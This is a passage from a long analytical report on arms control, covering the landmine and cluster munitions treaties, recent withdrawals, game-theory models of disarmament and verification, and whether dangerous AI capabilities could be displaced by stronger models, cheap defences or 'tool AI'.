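Neither treaty has permanent inspectors. Members report on their own stocks and can ask each other for explanations.

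### Negotiating without a veto

Earlier talks on mines took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose members decide by consensus. The members banned blinding lasers in 1995, but countries that relied on mines could block anything stronger than modest limits on these weapons.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of charities and activists, wanted a complete ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 sympathetic states. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he ended it by inviting governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the United States asked for exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines that it packed together with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and the United States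 was not among the 122 countries that signed the treaty in December 1997.

Norway used the same approach for cluster munitions in 2007, the year after Israel scattered huge numbers of bomblets over southern Lebanon. Tefera and colleagues would like to copy this "Oslo Process" for autonomous weapons. They note that, unlike in the consensus talks, governments had to accept the goal before they could take part, had a two-year deadline, could vote, and had campaigners in the room with them.

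These rules produced strong treaties quickly, but they also affected which countries joined. A government that badly wanted to keep the weapon could stay out, as Poland, Finland, Estonia and Latvia did with the cluster munitions treaty. A treaty can therefore look strict and still be what Downs and colleagues call shallow, because it requires little of most members that they would not have done anyway.

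### Stockpiles and casualties

According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaigners' own annual survey, 94 members of the mine ban treaty have destroyed more than 55 million anti-personnel mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by many years and still have stocks. JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* reports that members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks by 2023, 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets, and that none has used the weapon since joining.

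The effect on casualties is harder to judge. In the mid-1990s, campaigners and officials often estimated that mines killed or injured about 26,000 people a year. Since 1999 the Monitor has counted actual cases, including those from other unexploded weapons. It recorded roughly 9,000 casualties for 1999 and fewer than 3,500 for 2013, but the number then rose again. Common Dreams reports a total of 165,724 up to 2024, an average of about 6,400 a year. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports 6,929 casualties in 2025, up 10 percent on 2024.

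The old estimates can't be compared with the new counts, because nobody counted systematically before 1999 and the new counts miss many victims. The Monitor recorded only 293 casualties in Ukraine in 2024, so it must have missed most of the soldiers wounded there. The fall in recorded casualties up to 2013 is more reliable. Clearance under the treaty surely contributed to it, but so did the end of wars in Angola, Sri Lanka and elsewhere.

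Much of the later rise comes from places where the treaty has little effect. Myanmar, which never joined, had 1,891 casualties in 2025. Syria, another non-member, had 1,602 as refugees returned to mined land (Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026)). Improvised mines, many made by armed groups, now cause more casualties than factory-made ones.

Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, according to Mines Action Canada (2026). Humanity & Inclusion (2026) calls this the second-highest annual total on record.

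### Countries that did not join

For about two decades, many countries outside the mine treaty acted as though they partly accepted it. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. ICBL-CMC now lists 12 that still make them or might, and thinks only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are actively making or developing them. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the treaty, and has hardly used any since the 1991 Gulf War. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to use or transfer them except in defence of South Korea.

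That restraint has weakened. In November 2024 the same administration announced it was sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Russia, which used to abstain on the annual United Nations resolution supporting the treaty, was the only country to vote against the resolution in 2024.

The United States also announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Israel had said in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States. Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026) adds that in August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. Israel, the United States or both also allegedly used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026, but the researchers who track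 their use could not verify the allegations (The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026)).

### Were the weapons useless?

Campaigners for a ban on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s made a military argument as well as a humanitarian one. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts, endorsed by dozens of serving and retired officers, which found that the mines had rarely made much difference. An enemy could usually breach a minefield that nobody was watching, and mines also killed the soldiers who laid them. That year 15 retired American generals and admirals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, urged President Bill Clinton to accept a ban.

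Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* suggests that negotiating a humanitarian ban can itself lower a weapon's perceived value. This seems plausible, since officers who expect to lose a weapon have a reason to plan without it. But it also means that the treaty may have caused some of the low opinion of mines after 1997.

The military case against cluster munitions was always weaker than the case against landmines. If an explosion's lethal radius grows with the cube root of the charge, a shell that divides its charge among 64 bomblets gives each one a quarter of the original radius and a sixteenth of the area. If those areas don't overlap, the bomblets together cover four times as much ground as a single explosion. The wider coverage is very useful against troops in the open or scattered along a trench.

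Cluster munitions leave many unexploded bomblets behind because each shell scatters so many. The Pentagon said that no more than 2.35 percent of the bomblets it first sent to Ukraine would fail to explode. At that rate, 1,000 shells with 72 bomblets each would leave about 1,700 unexploded bomblets on the ground, and deminers have often found much higher failure rates.

Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the treaty, have both used cluster munitions since 2022. When the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023, President Biden said Ukraine was running out of ordinary shells, so they were partly a substitute. But Ukraine kept asking for more and used them widely, which shows that cluster munitions are still useful to a modern army.

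The evidence on mines is more mixed. In June 2023 Ukrainian brigades with Western tanks attacked Russian lines in the Zaporizhzhia region and stalled in very deep minefields. Most of the mines that stopped the tanks were anti-vehicle mines, which the Ottawa Convention permits. Anti-personnel mines made the fields harder to clear, especially after Russian fire destroyed the clearing vehicles and engineers had to work on foot.

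Drones have since weakened some of the objections to mines. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, argued against leaving the treaty, saying that mines did little against armoured units, that other weapons worked better and that guarding minefields around the clock took too many people. But a drone can watch a minefield cheaply and can lay new mines behind the enemy's lines. Russian troops also began to attack more often in small groups on foot, and anti-personnel mines work best against such attacks. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, cited this change in tactics as the reason for sending mines to Ukraine.

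ICBL-CMC says Russia has used at least 13 types of anti-personnel mine in Ukraine. It also cites growing signs that Ukraine, a member of the treaty, uses them too. These include posts by a Ukrainian unit that apparently dropped mines from drones to stop Russians slipping through its positions. By February 2026, Ukraine listed about 132,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of England, as possibly contaminated with mines and other explosives.

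It is hard to tell how much anti-personnel mines add to a defence that also has anti-vehicle mines, artillery and thousands of drones. Kalniņš may still be right that armies have better weapons. But the war shows that anti-personnel mines are worth something to an army short of infantry, and that a judgement based on twentieth-century wars was not permanent.

### The withdrawals

| Country | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
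|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | September 2024 | March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Anti-personnel mines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Anti-personnel mines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Anti-personnel mines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its government argued that it could not safely give up a weapon that Russia was using freely nearby. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention because the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed two weeks later.

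The ministers did not say that their armies urgently needed mines, and some of their own commanders had recently said they did not. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was no need to leave the treaty at present. In 2022 the Finnish armed forces had said that mines were not "a critical and necessary capability". The governments may have wanted to reassure voters and warn Russia as much as to lay mines. But Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will start producing them.

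The treaty's rules also encouraged them to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the country is at war by then, in which case it must wait until the war ends. The rule is meant to hold members to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a country that expects a war a reason to leave while still at peace. Finland's prime minister said in April 2025 that his country faced no immediate military threat.

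Ukraine could not leave the treaty because it was already at war. In July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended, arguing that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it joined. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected. ICBL-CMC answers that a ban meant to apply in every war cannot lapse because a war has started. ICBL-CMC seems right about the law, but Ukraine's government evidently thought obeying the ban would lead to more deaths. A Ukrainian demining official quoted in ICBL-CMC's report said moral considerations "have no place when defending oneself".

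### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the treaties point out that most members have stayed. The Ottawa Convention still has 162 members, including Lebanon, which joined in 2026 despite its conflict with Israel. The cluster munitions treaty had 112 members in September 2025, after Vanuatu joined (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty*, 2025). All five departing countries border Russia, so countries elsewhere may not follow them.

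The point about geography is true but only partly reassuring. Of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, only Norway has remained in the mine treaty. Most other treaty members have little use for mines, so their commitment has not been tested in the same way. The treaty has also come under strain far from Russia. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a treaty member, of laying new mines on their border after one maimed a Thai soldier. Cambodia denied it, but a British-based expert judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for no more than a few months.

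Defenders also say stigma still discourages countries from using these weapons. Tefera and colleagues think the cluster munitions treaty has damaged the reputations of countries that use them. There is some evidence of this pressure. The United States waited more than two years before sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and chose types that become inert when their batteries run down. Ukraine promised to investigate reports that its forces had fired mines into the occupied city of Izium in 2022. The five departing countries gave notice instead of cheating. But ICBL-CMC itself calls the public reaction of other members "relatively muted", and no government seems to have suffered much for leaving.

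The earlier model helps to explain why the mine ban spread so easily and why it broke down where it did. Russia keeps its mines whatever Finland does, so Finland gets V − R with mines and S − R without them, and R doesn't affect its choice. If V is 4 and S is 6, Finland can give up mines without inspectors or any promise from Russia. If V then rises to 10, Finland will stay in the treaty only if the political damage from leaving is greater than the 4 it would gain. The threat of retaliation helps to sustain a treaty between rivals, but it was missing here because Russia had never given up mines and so could not respond to Finland's departure by taking them up again.

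The treaty still has some effect on the countries that left. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012. Poland, which signed in 1997, destroyed a similar number, most of them before it ratified the treaty. Both now have to pay for new ones. Ukraine was due to destroy its remaining mines by 2010 but still had almost 3.4 million when it last reported its stockpile.

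## What the cases have in common and where they differ

States gave up most of the weapons in the seven cases after finding a better use for the money. Only the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the INF Treaty clearly made rivals do without weapons that each wanted regardless of what the other did, and all of those treaties have ended. The table below compares the cases, using two rows for each of the two cases that cover weapons with different histories.

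| Weapon | Main reason for giving it up | What took over the job | What an agreement added | Verification | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Aircraft did more for the same money | Aircraft carriers, later missiles | About 15 years of smaller fleets, before carriers took over | No inspectors, but ships were easy to count | Building race resumed in 1937; "Trump class" proposal in 2025 |
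| Chemical weapons | Little use against protected troops, plus fear of retaliation and a taboo | Ordinary explosives | Destruction of declared stocks, including Russia's | International inspectors | Syrian attacks; tear gas in Ukraine |
| Biological weapons | The United States saw little use for them | Nuclear weapons | Little, because the Soviet Union cheated | None | Huge secret Soviet programme |
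| Short-range nuclear weapons | Accurate conventional weapons, and fear for the safety of Soviet warheads | Guided conventional weapons | Faster and probably deeper Soviet cuts | None | Russian warheads in Belarus; new American sea-launched missile |
| Nuclear-powered bombers and missiles | Better ways to reach the same targets | Ballistic missiles and refuelled bombers | No agreement | None | Russia's Burevestnik |
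| First ballistic missiles | Slow to fuel and easy to destroy | Minuteman and Polaris | A deadline for removing the Jupiters from Turkey | None for the Jupiters | None |
| Missile defences | Easy to overwhelm | Nothing | Delay to some later experiments | Satellites and other intelligence | American withdrawal in 2002; Golden Dome |
| Intermediate-range missiles | Each side feared the other's more than it valued its own | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft, in part | Destruction of 2,692 missiles | Inspectors, some of them resident | Treaty ended in 2019; both sides built new missiles |
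| Landmines and cluster munitions | Most members had little use for them, and campaigners made them shameful | Anti-vehicle mines and other weapons | Destruction of large stocks, and some stigma | Members report on themselves | Five countries left the mine treaty; Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty |

Nearly every weapon in the table has come back in some form, or somebody has proposed bringing it back. Several of these reversals came after the weapon became more useful. Russia valued its short-range nuclear weapons more once NATO had the stronger conventional forces, and Finland changed its mind about mines after Russia invaded Ukraine.

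### Where the model fits badly

The earlier model compares a weapon's value (V) with what else the money would buy (S) and the harm a rival's weapon does (R).

The easiest cases are those in which S had risen above V, because the owner then gives up the weapon whatever its rival does. Battleships after 1945, the Atlas and Thor missiles, Project Pluto and the missile defence site that Congress closed in 1976 all fit this description. The nuclear-powered bomber fits less well. The model assumes that V is known, but the aircraft never flew and the Joint Chiefs could not state a requirement for it, so Kennedy had to weigh a guess at its value against a further cost of a billion dollars. The Jupiters fit poorly for a different reason, which is that the model has only two players and one kind of weapon. Turkey valued the Jupiters on its soil more than the United States did, and Washington used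 them to help get Soviet missiles removed from Cuba.

Battleships in 1922 and intermediate-range missiles in 1987 both posed Prisoners' Dilemmas, with V − S positive but smaller than R. In the model, a state either keeps a weapon or gives it up, but the naval treaties shared out battleships in fixed ratios, and Japan left largely because it resented its share. The INF Treaty did abolish the missiles it covered, but the model includes only two rivals, so it leaves out China, which was one of the main reasons the United States left the treaty.

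Chemical stockpiles were closer to a Stag Hunt, in which the weapon's value, V, falls once the rival disarms. That may be one reason the Chemical Weapons Convention is still in force and the INF Treaty is not. A country has little use for gas when its rival has no gas to deter, whereas a Pershing II would have been useful to NATO even if the Soviet Union had scrapped every SS-20. The model also assumes that giving up a weapon saves money, but destroying the American gas cost roughly $40 billion.

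A model of two similar rivals does not fit biological weapons, because S was greater than V for the United States but less than V for the Soviet Union.

The nuclear cuts of 1991 fit worst. R measures the harm a rival does by keeping its weapons, but Bush feared that the Soviet government would lose control of them and that warheads would end up with new governments or thieves. He gave up weapons of little value partly to help a rival keep control of its arsenal long enough to dismantle it.

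Most members of the Ottawa Convention gave up mines without a particular rival in mind. They acted because of the harm to people, mainly civilians, often in other countries and years after the fighting. None of the three quantities measures that harm, unless a government counts the disgrace of using mines as a reduction in V.

### Military value and horribleness

Scharre and Lamberth explain the record of arms control with two factors, desirability and feasibility. States decide whether a limit is desirable by weighing a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of provoking a war or an arms race. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can follow it, whether states can check on each other and how many must take part.

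Submarines show why the ability to follow a rule matters. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried to comply at first, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship, and the rule collapsed.

How horrible a weapon is seems to have little effect by itself on whether countries give it up. Nuclear weapons are far more inhumane than gas, yet nine countries keep them, while almost every country has renounced gas. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this difference to military value, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are "not especially valuable".

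This conclusion could easily become circular. If the only evidence that a weapon had little value is that states gave it up, no case could count against the conclusion. Scharre and Lamberth avoid the extreme version by arguing that if military value were the only consideration, far more states would use gas, since even the threat of it hampers an enemy.

*Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) examines how lawyers and diplomats have tried to restrict weapons since ancient times, and lists six traits that affect whether states will accept a limit: how effective the weapon is, how new, how widely deployed, how treatable its wounds are, how far it would upset the military or social order, and how notorious it has become. Watts thinks effectiveness probably matters most, especially the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons can't. Flamethrowers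 and napalm, for example, can reach soldiers deep inside fortifications. They cause dreadful burns, and campaigners have tried hard to outlaw them, but armies may still legally use them against enemy troops.

Watts's assessment of gas weakens the best evidence that a taboo held it back, which comes from the Pacific war. Watts judges gas far inferior to portable incendiary weapons for reaching protected troops, because it is slow and expensive, lingers, and can blow back on the attacker. American troops in the Pacific had flamethrowers, so gas might have helped them less in clearing caves than Price and Tannenwald suppose, although many Americans died clearing caves even with flamethrowers.

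Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, combines Watts's findings with her own into a list of twelve features that make a ban more likely to succeed. They include an ineffective weapon, another way to do its job, earlier rules on similar weapons, a clear and narrow scope, and violations that others can identify. The list is a sensible checklist, but nobody can tell from it which features made past bans succeed, because history offers only a few dozen bans and several of the features tend to occur together. For example, a weapon that armies have not yet deployed is also one they have had little chance to find useful.

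Success is also hard to judge. Scharre and Lamberth's appendix lists 44 attempts at arms control, beginning in ancient India, and rates only six as plain failures. But the successes include bans on weapons in Antarctica, on the moon and on the seabed, where few governments badly wanted to put any. The appendix also rates the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", though the exceptions include the largest germ weapons programme in history.

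Their account of landmines has held up better. In 2022 they wrote that mines had clear military value and that many countries might have felt they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. They added that other countries might now look at Ukraine and wonder whether the goodwill from signing was worth the military disadvantage. According to SIPRI, Lithuania became the first state to leave a humanitarian arms control treaty when it left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

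### The ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, because states agreed to it before anybody had used the weapon in war. In 1995, states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Twenty years later, Crootof wrote that no state had used one in an armed conflict.

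Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers during the negotiations on the original convention, but other states rejected it, partly because they feared it would also restrict the lasers that armies use to measure distances and mark targets. The United States resisted a ban until 1995. Watts cites reports that the US Army then had at least ten laser weapons in development, although they seem to have been meant mainly to disable enemy sensors rather than eyes.

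The negotiators succeeded by banning very little. Armies may still use lasers for aiming, even if the lasers blind someone by accident. They may also use "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, and even lasers designed to kill. Watts adds that a laser travels in a straight line, so it can reach few targets that other direct-fire weapons can't. In the earlier model's terms, S was at least close to V, and armies lost almost nothing by accepting the ban.

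The Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) puts more weight on timing. States agreed on a narrow restriction on lasers before armies relied on them, but tried to restrict mines only after these had become part of ordinary defence planning. Some of those states have now gone back to mines.

Banning a weapon early probably helps, since no army has to give up a weapon it has trained with. But the Hague declaration of 1899 banned gas shells before anybody had built one, and by 1918 armies had fired 66 million of them. Generals in the First World War hoped gas would break a deadlock, and nobody seems to have had comparable hopes for blinding lasers. The laser ban is good evidence that an early ban can last when armies have a substitute, but it is little evidence about weapons without one.

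### Reciprocity in 48 wars

The political scientist James Morrow studied how well enemies kept the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's book, Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan, and scored each side's compliance on nine subjects, including the treatment of prisoners and civilians. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, they were more likely to show restraint, but each was also more likely to answer the other's violations with its own.

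Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* reported that democracies were more likely to comply with a treaty if they had ratified it, but that ratification made no difference to how non-democracies behaved. This suggests that ratification works mainly as a signal, and that enemies have to enforce the rules themselves.

Chilton's main example of reciprocity is Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War. About 4 percent of the Western prisoners in German camps died, compared with 57 percent of the Soviet ones. Unlike the Western powers, the Soviet Union had not ratified the treaty on prisoners. Reciprocity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nazi ideology treated Slavs as subhuman and German planners expected millions of Soviet people to starve.

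*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2011), however, examined every war between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions spared civilians more than others did. This may be compatible with the earlier result, because enemies that each hold prisoners can retaliate against each other, but a losing country often cannot retaliate for attacks on its civilians.

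Morrow's results apply to weapons only in part, because he studied what armies did in war, not what they kept in their arsenals. The use of gas in the Second World War fits his account well. His conclusion that "unilateral restraint is rare", which Lamberth and Scharre quote, fits less well, because the United States gave up biological weapons and Project Pluto without waiting for other countries to act. It could do so because it thought it was losing little, whereas an army that spares a tempting target in the middle of a war usually gives up more.

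Chilton says that, in Morrow's theory, treaties matter because they reveal states' existing preferences, not because they change them. If so, some of the states that ratified would have behaved well without a treaty, and the difference in behavior between them and states that did not ratify overstates what the treaties achieved.

### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspectors learn too much. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed international weapons inspectors, and other governments suspected it of hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors because he feared the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow him. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that his weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

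They find the same difficulty between the world wars. Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have needed, because they might have revealed its military weaknesses. France insisted on inspections because it had no other way to be sure Germany remained weaker. Limits on battleships didn't need inspections, because spies could count the ships.

The earlier model can include the harm from exposed secrets. With V=10, S=6 and R=7, a deal requires a better than 57 percent chance of catching a cheat. Suppose inspections good enough to achieve this also expose secrets, which lowers each side's payoff by c. Honest states then get 6 − c each, compared with 3 if both keep the weapon. If c is more than 3, the deal fails, even though both sides would have liked the limit. Satellites and spies add almost nothing to c, because each side is exposed to them with or without a deal.

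The cases fit this fairly well. The naval treaties and the ABM Treaty operated without inspectors, and the INF Treaty allowed them only at listed sites. The biological weapons case fits less well, because the Soviet Union probably resisted inspectors mainly to hide its cheating.

Tefera and colleagues, working with a database at Uppsala University, sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. Under the strictest agreements, an independent body checks what states say they are doing. Other agreements require states to report on themselves, or only let them raise concerns with each other. The largest group, the nearly 40 percent mentioned earlier, has no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

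Tefera and colleagues regard the missing oversight as a political choice that leaves agreements fragile. That is fair for a treaty like the Biological Weapons Convention, but some other agreements may not need oversight, because the parties don't want the weapon or can already see what their rivals are building. A count that weights every agreement equally doesn't distinguish these from the agreements where missing oversight is dangerous. The decline since the 1990s is more worrying, though part of it may reflect how many agreements the end of the Cold War had made possible.

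### Did states give up anything that mattered?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, ridicules the assumption that hostile states are "willing to limit the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It cites the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book argued that arms control must fail. Such a sceptic can accept that past bans succeeded and still find no hope in them, because they may have succeeded only where nobody wanted the weapon. Downs and colleagues' warning about orchestras that switch to easier music supports this view, and so do most of the seven cases.

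To test the claim, we need a measure of a weapon's worth that doesn't depend on whether states limited it. The best available is probably how states behaved just before and after an agreement. The parties rushed to build once the naval and INF limits ended, which shows that they had wanted the weapons and had gone without them, for about 15 years under the naval limits and 30 under the INF Treaty. Both agreements ended, and Russia cheated on the INF Treaty for years. Those are fair objections about how long such agreements last, but the original claim was that states don't make them.

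The limited spread of nuclear weapons is even harder for the sceptic to explain, because these weapons were clearly useful. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Only nine have them today, and governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. But many of the countries that went without had an American promise of protection, which partly substituted for having their own weapons, and others faced heavy pressure. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises kept their weapons. The treaty is therefore much better evidence that states will forgo acquiring a powerful weapon than that they will surrender one they already have.

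Matthijs Maas, who warned that hindsight makes abandoned weapons look unworkable, has countered the sceptics with a list of about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology.

Some of the seven cases support his view. Project Pluto sounds absurd today, but its engine ran at full power. Biological weapons are reputed to be useless, but American tests had gone well and the Soviet Union thought them worth an enormous programme. In most cases, however, officials had a low opinion of the weapon before they gave it up, so that opinion can't be a product of hindsight. The Joint Chiefs doubted the nuclear-powered bomber in 1959, and the Admiralty was already spending its money on frigates instead of battleships in 1950.

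Maas's list also can't show how common restraint is. He looked for cases of restraint without making a matching count of the technologies that states considered and then built, and he says that many of the entries need much more analysis. Suppose that states have turned down 100 promising weapons, 20 of them out of restraint, and that historians have mistaken half of those 20 for technical failures. The record would show ten cases of restraint instead of 20, but even the correct count would be only a fifth of the weapons turned down. If Maas is right about hindsight, the record understates restraint, but we don't know by how much.

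The research group AI Impacts has looked for examples outside the military, where the value of a technology may be easier to estimate. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three of them:

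- Geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, could reduce global warming. The benefits might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, at about a thousandth of the cost, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
- Nuclear power has spread much less than it might have. Italy banned it, and American safety rules have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
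- Human challenge trials deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but researchers ran the first one for a covid vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines by other means.

Social norms accounted for much of the restraint in these cases, especially where regulators could enforce them. The public blames regulators for approving something that goes wrong, but rarely for blocking something useful. The taboo on geoengineering research depended on a few scientists. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

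These cases are clearer examples of people forgoing something valuable than most weapons are. But AI Impacts chose them because they looked like restraint, so they can't be used to estimate how often restraint happens. Its biggest doubt is whether the people who held back could have kept the gains. Most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine, for example, would have gone to the public rather than to Pfizer. The cases also involve much less rivalry than an arms race. A navy that stopped building battleships in 1921 had good reason to fear other countries' battleships, whereas Italy can ban nuclear power without fearing France's reactors.

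## Could AI capabilities be given up because something better replaces them?

Obsolescence removed more of the weapons in the seven cases than agreements did, and it needs no treaty or inspectors. If dangerous AI became obsolete, governments would not have to trust each other. A stronger system, a cheap defence or a safer design might displace it, or its funders might lose interest. Some of this will probably happen to particular models and uses of AI, but it is much less likely to happen to AI capabilities in general, because they are becoming cheaper and more useful every year.

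### Replacement by a stronger model

AI companies regularly retire old models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025 because it had better models. Navies replaced battleships with aircraft carriers in much the same way, and neither change was a form of restraint. The newer models could do more than GPT-4, so any worries about its capabilities applied even more strongly to them.

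An AI capability doesn't disappear when a better one replaces it. A navy that scraps a battleship would have to build another to get it back, but anyone can keep a copy of an open model, one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. According to *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, by the research group Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several general tests. Epoch AI infers that a company that stopped improving its models would soon lose its advantage. AI companies therefore have a reason to build stronger models when old ones are superseded, just as each new battleship once gave rival navies a reason to build a bigger one.

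### Defeat by a cheap defence

Masks made gas much less useful as a weapon, and a good defence might do the same to a particular use of AI. Automated cyberattack is a useful test of this because both attackers and defenders already use AI.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers are combining network security testing software with cheap open models. The resulting agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But they exploit no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy, so they are easy to detect for now.

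So a fairly cheap defence exists, but it is harder to apply than a gas mask. An army can buy masks once and order every soldier to wear one, whereas thousands of separate organisations have to decide to repair their networks each time someone finds another flaw. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years.

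Cheaper attacks also raise the standard defenders have to meet. Suppose a break-in is worth $50,000 to a criminal and each attempt costs $500. Attacking pays if more than one attempt in 100 succeeds. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $5, attacking pays if more than one in 10,000 succeeds. To keep attacks unprofitable, defenders would have to hold the success rate to a hundredth of the old limit.

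Defenders can use AI too, but not as freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the reasoning of Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official. An attacker's program can easily detect whether a break-in has worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defender's program has no such clear signal, and it acts on systems that people are using, so a bad patch could cut off a whole company as effectively as an attack. A person therefore has to approve each step, and Chismon thinks automated defence can't yet be relied on.

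The NCSC's reassurance about familiar weaknesses may not hold for long either. On 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, although the testers had planted no flaw for them to find. The NCSC now wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install updates within hours. The attacks it described in November relied on cheap open models. If open models are about a year behind in hacking, as they are on general tests, criminals could have the newer ability by the end of 2027.

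Even if defenders could stop every AI attack, only that use of AI would become obsolete, just as masks made gas less useful but left chemistry as useful as before. Unlike a mask, which works without gas, the defence against AI attacks partly depends on AI. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says that AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Better defences are worth funding, but they give everyone another reason to want capable models.

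### Replacement by a safer design

Minuteman was a better missile than Atlas and less dangerous to have in a crisis, so the US Air Force gave up nothing for the extra safety. A safer kind of AI might displace a more dangerous kind just as easily if it also did the job better.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, has proposed "tool AI" as a substitute for artificial general intelligence (AGI). On his website, Keep The Future Human, he defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Tool AI lacks at least one of these. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, excelled at Go but could do nothing else. A small language model can produce text on almost any topic but is neither very capable nor independent.

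Tool AI can still be dangerous, and Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He thinks systems with two of the three properties would need careful management. In his view, people should make the important decisions, and any system that acts by itself should come with a stated probability that it will exceed its limits and a good reason to believe that number. Ideally, engineers would prove mathematically that a person can always switch the system off. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes AI will help them do the same for much larger ones.

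Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping at AI tools instead of building AGI, because they have barely begun to use the systems they already have and many of the best scientific systems are narrow. Aguirre would rather give powerful tools to the world's biologists and chemists than build a data centre full of artificial ones. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real loss. But if AGI has some unique benefit, he says, people can wait until they know how to build it safely, and almost everyone will still get to enjoy it.

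This argument is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but it is less persuasive to someone who is ill now or to a company whose competitor won't wait.

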